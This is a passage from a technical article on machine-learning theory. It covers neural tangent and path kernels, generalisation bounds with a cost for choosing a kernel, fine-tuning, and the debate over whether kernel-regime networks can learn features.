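where k_t is the tangent kernel at time t, T is the end of training, and rᵢ(t) is the error on training example i. Pedro Domingos published this result in 2020 and concluded that models trained by gradient descent are approximately kernel machines. The path kernel is the integral of k_t(x, x′) over the whole of training.

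A standard kernel machine has one fixed coefficient per training example, but here the coefficients also depend on the input x. Suppose training lasts one unit of time, and the error on some example is 1 in the first half and 0.2 in the second. One test input has a kernel value with that example of 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, and another has 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. Both have a path-kernel value of 0.5, but the example changes the first prediction by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, so no single coefficient can produce both changes.

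For this reason, Atanasov and colleagues do not count the construction as a traditional kernel method. Without fixed coefficients, the formula αᵀKα for the norm does not apply, and the formula for f does not show that the learned function lies in the path kernel's space. Silent alignment is an exception, because when k_t changes only in scale, the weighting over time is the same for every x and the coefficients are constant.

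*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the result to stochastic gradient descent, momentum and Adam. The expected output has the same form, up to an error proportional to the learning rate. For Adam, the inner product gives different weights to different gradient coordinates. The assumptions exclude ReLU networks.

An exact formula also exists for a single gradient step of any size. It takes the inner product of the gradient at x, averaged along the step, and the gradient at xᵢ at the start of the step. This inner product is generally not symmetric in the two inputs, so it is not a kernel. All these identities hold for random labels as well as true ones. They describe how training examples influence a prediction, but they do not bound test error.

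### The price of choosing a kernel

The norm-based bound assumes that the kernel does not depend on the training data. One can relax this assumption by paying for the choice. Suppose we list M possible kernels before seeing the data and want the bound to hold for all of them at once. Each kernel then gets an equal share of the allowed failure probability δ, and the confidence term in the bound becomes

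√(ln(M/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, choosing among a million kernels raises this term only from 0.012 to 0.029.

An after-kernel comes from a much longer list, because every setting of the weights may give a different kernel. A million weights stored with 8 bits each allow 2^8,000,000 settings, which makes the term about 17. To keep the term at 0.1, the learned kernel would need a description of fewer than 300 bits in a code fixed beforehand. Counting settings is crude, and using structure can give a much smaller term, as it does for the Banach norm of networks with one hidden layer.

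Splitting the data avoids this problem. Vyas and colleagues did this in effect in their fresh-data test, learning the kernel from n examples and fitting it to n others. The ordinary bound then applies to the refitted kernel machine, though not to the original network, and this approach uses twice the data. The bound also requires the refitted function to have a small norm, which a low test error does not establish.

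### Kernels from pretrained networks

Fine-tuning splits the data in the same way. A developer trains a network on a large general dataset, then continues training it on a smaller one for a particular task. The tangent kernel at the pretrained weights is fixed before fine-tuning begins. If none of the fine-tuning examples influenced the pretraining, the norm-based bound applies to the change that fine-tuning makes in the linear approximation. The norm of that change is at most the distance the weights move.

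The bound describes real fine-tuning only if the kernel also stays nearly constant throughout. By the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, this is more likely when the initial error is small. A pretrained network that almost solves the new task starts with a small error, so its weights need not move far. Adding a new output layer with random weights can make both the initial error and the required movement much larger.

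A valid bound may still be uninformative. Wei and colleagues tested random and pretrained kernels, and the bound tended to rise with more data while the test error fell. Even if a small norm explained why fine-tuning generalises, it would not explain why pretraining produced such a suitable kernel.

### Feature learning and transfer

Fine-tuning works because a pretrained network has learned features that are useful for other tasks. The Alignment Forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* (GP stands for Gaussian process) draws on work by Greg Yang to argue that tangent-kernel models cannot reproduce this. In the infinite-width kernel limit, training does not change the output of each hidden unit. A unit that detects cars would therefore have to exist already in the random initial network, which the post calls extremely unlikely.

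In the comments on the post, johnswentworth objected that a useful feature might be a combination of many units rather than a single unit. Some combinations do change substantially, including the network's output. Training on one task also changes the starting function for the next, which could help even if the kernel is constant. The post's author agreed that some transfer is possible but called it the minimum that any learning method could have.

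Suppose a kernel-regime network learns a target a completely and then trains on a few noiseless examples of a target b. Kernel theory predicts the same squared error on b as if the network had started from zero and learned b − a. If b equals a, the error is zero. If b is unrelated to a but similar in size and smoothness, the error is typically twice what it would have been without the first task, and if b = −a, it is four times what it would have been. By contrast, a kernel learned from a works equally well for learning −a from zero, because a and −a have the same norm in every kernel.

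An apparent demonstration of transfer by Maddox and colleagues used the tangent kernel of a network already trained in the ordinary way, so the features came from that training. Another study compared standard networks with their starting kernels and found accuracy gaps of 0.5 points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on part of ImageNet. The critic said that this moved them moderately towards the post's view. The growing gap fits the idea that harder tasks depend more on feature learning, but the study did not test transfer directly.

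In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) argue more formally that features can change during training even at infinite width. Yang and Hu had found that word representations from the infinite-width kernel were useless for completing analogies. St-Arnaud and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single hidden layer and inputs that treat all words as unrelated. They prove that, with more layers, the inner product between the last hidden layer's outputs for two inputs changes during training.

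This is compatible with the usual theory. If each of m units changes by about 1/√m, the layer's output vector moves a distance of order 1, while its length is of order √m. The relative change therefore vanishes as m grows, and the tangent kernel stays constant. The result does not alter which RKHS describes the trained network, or the network's norm in that space.

Their experiment is harder to interpret. When they increased the width from 10,000 to 30,000, the average change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 to 10.6. The largest change in a single unit also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, although the theory predicts a fall of about 40%. These networks were evidently not yet following the infinite-width limit.

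### Theories in which the kernel adapts

A theory of feature learning has to predict how the kernel changes. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, explain why this is difficult. Under the squared loss and gradient flow, the error e, as a function of the input, obeys

de/dt = −Me

where M is the operator that averages a function against the current tangent kernel. The equation is exact, but the change in M depends on the network's second derivatives, their change depends on the third derivatives, and so on without end.

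Kernel theory stops the sequence by holding M constant. Other theories use a limit, such as the mean-field scaling for networks with one hidden layer, in which the equations close even though the kernel changes. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Bordelon and colleagues that uses this approach to study how feature learning makes error fall faster with scale.

Their own theory replaces the unknown derivatives with statistics about how many settings of the weights produce each function. It predicts that noise in training makes the largest eigenvalues of M correspond to directions that many settings can produce, which for ReLU networks are the smooth ones. This would explain why smooth functions keep a small norm while the kernel changes, as a norm-based explanation requires. But the theory assumes noise of equal strength in every direction, and the noise from ordinary small batches is stronger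 in some directions than in others.

Let W be a layer's weight matrix and g the gradient of the network's output with respect to that layer's input. After training, WᵀW tends to resemble the average of ggᵀ. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this relation, called the neural feature ansatz, among the simple empirical laws of the field. Recursive feature machines apply the same idea to an ordinary kernel method. They fit a kernel machine, compute the average of ggᵀ for its inputs, use it to stretch the inputs along the directions in which the fitted function varies most, and fit again.

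Suppose the target depends on one of 100 coordinates and has a linear and a cubic part. A first fit to a few thousand examples can learn the linear part, which reveals the coordinate. After stretching, the kernel no longer has to treat all 171,600 independent cubic functions alike, so the cubic part can have a much smaller norm. But if the target is purely cubic, the first fit learns almost nothing and gives little guidance about where to stretch.

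Such a kernel can also take far fewer bits to describe than an after-kernel. A single direction in 100 coordinates, stored with 8 bits per coordinate, takes 800 bits. By the counting argument, about 28,000 examples are enough to reduce the penalty for choosing that direction to 0.1.
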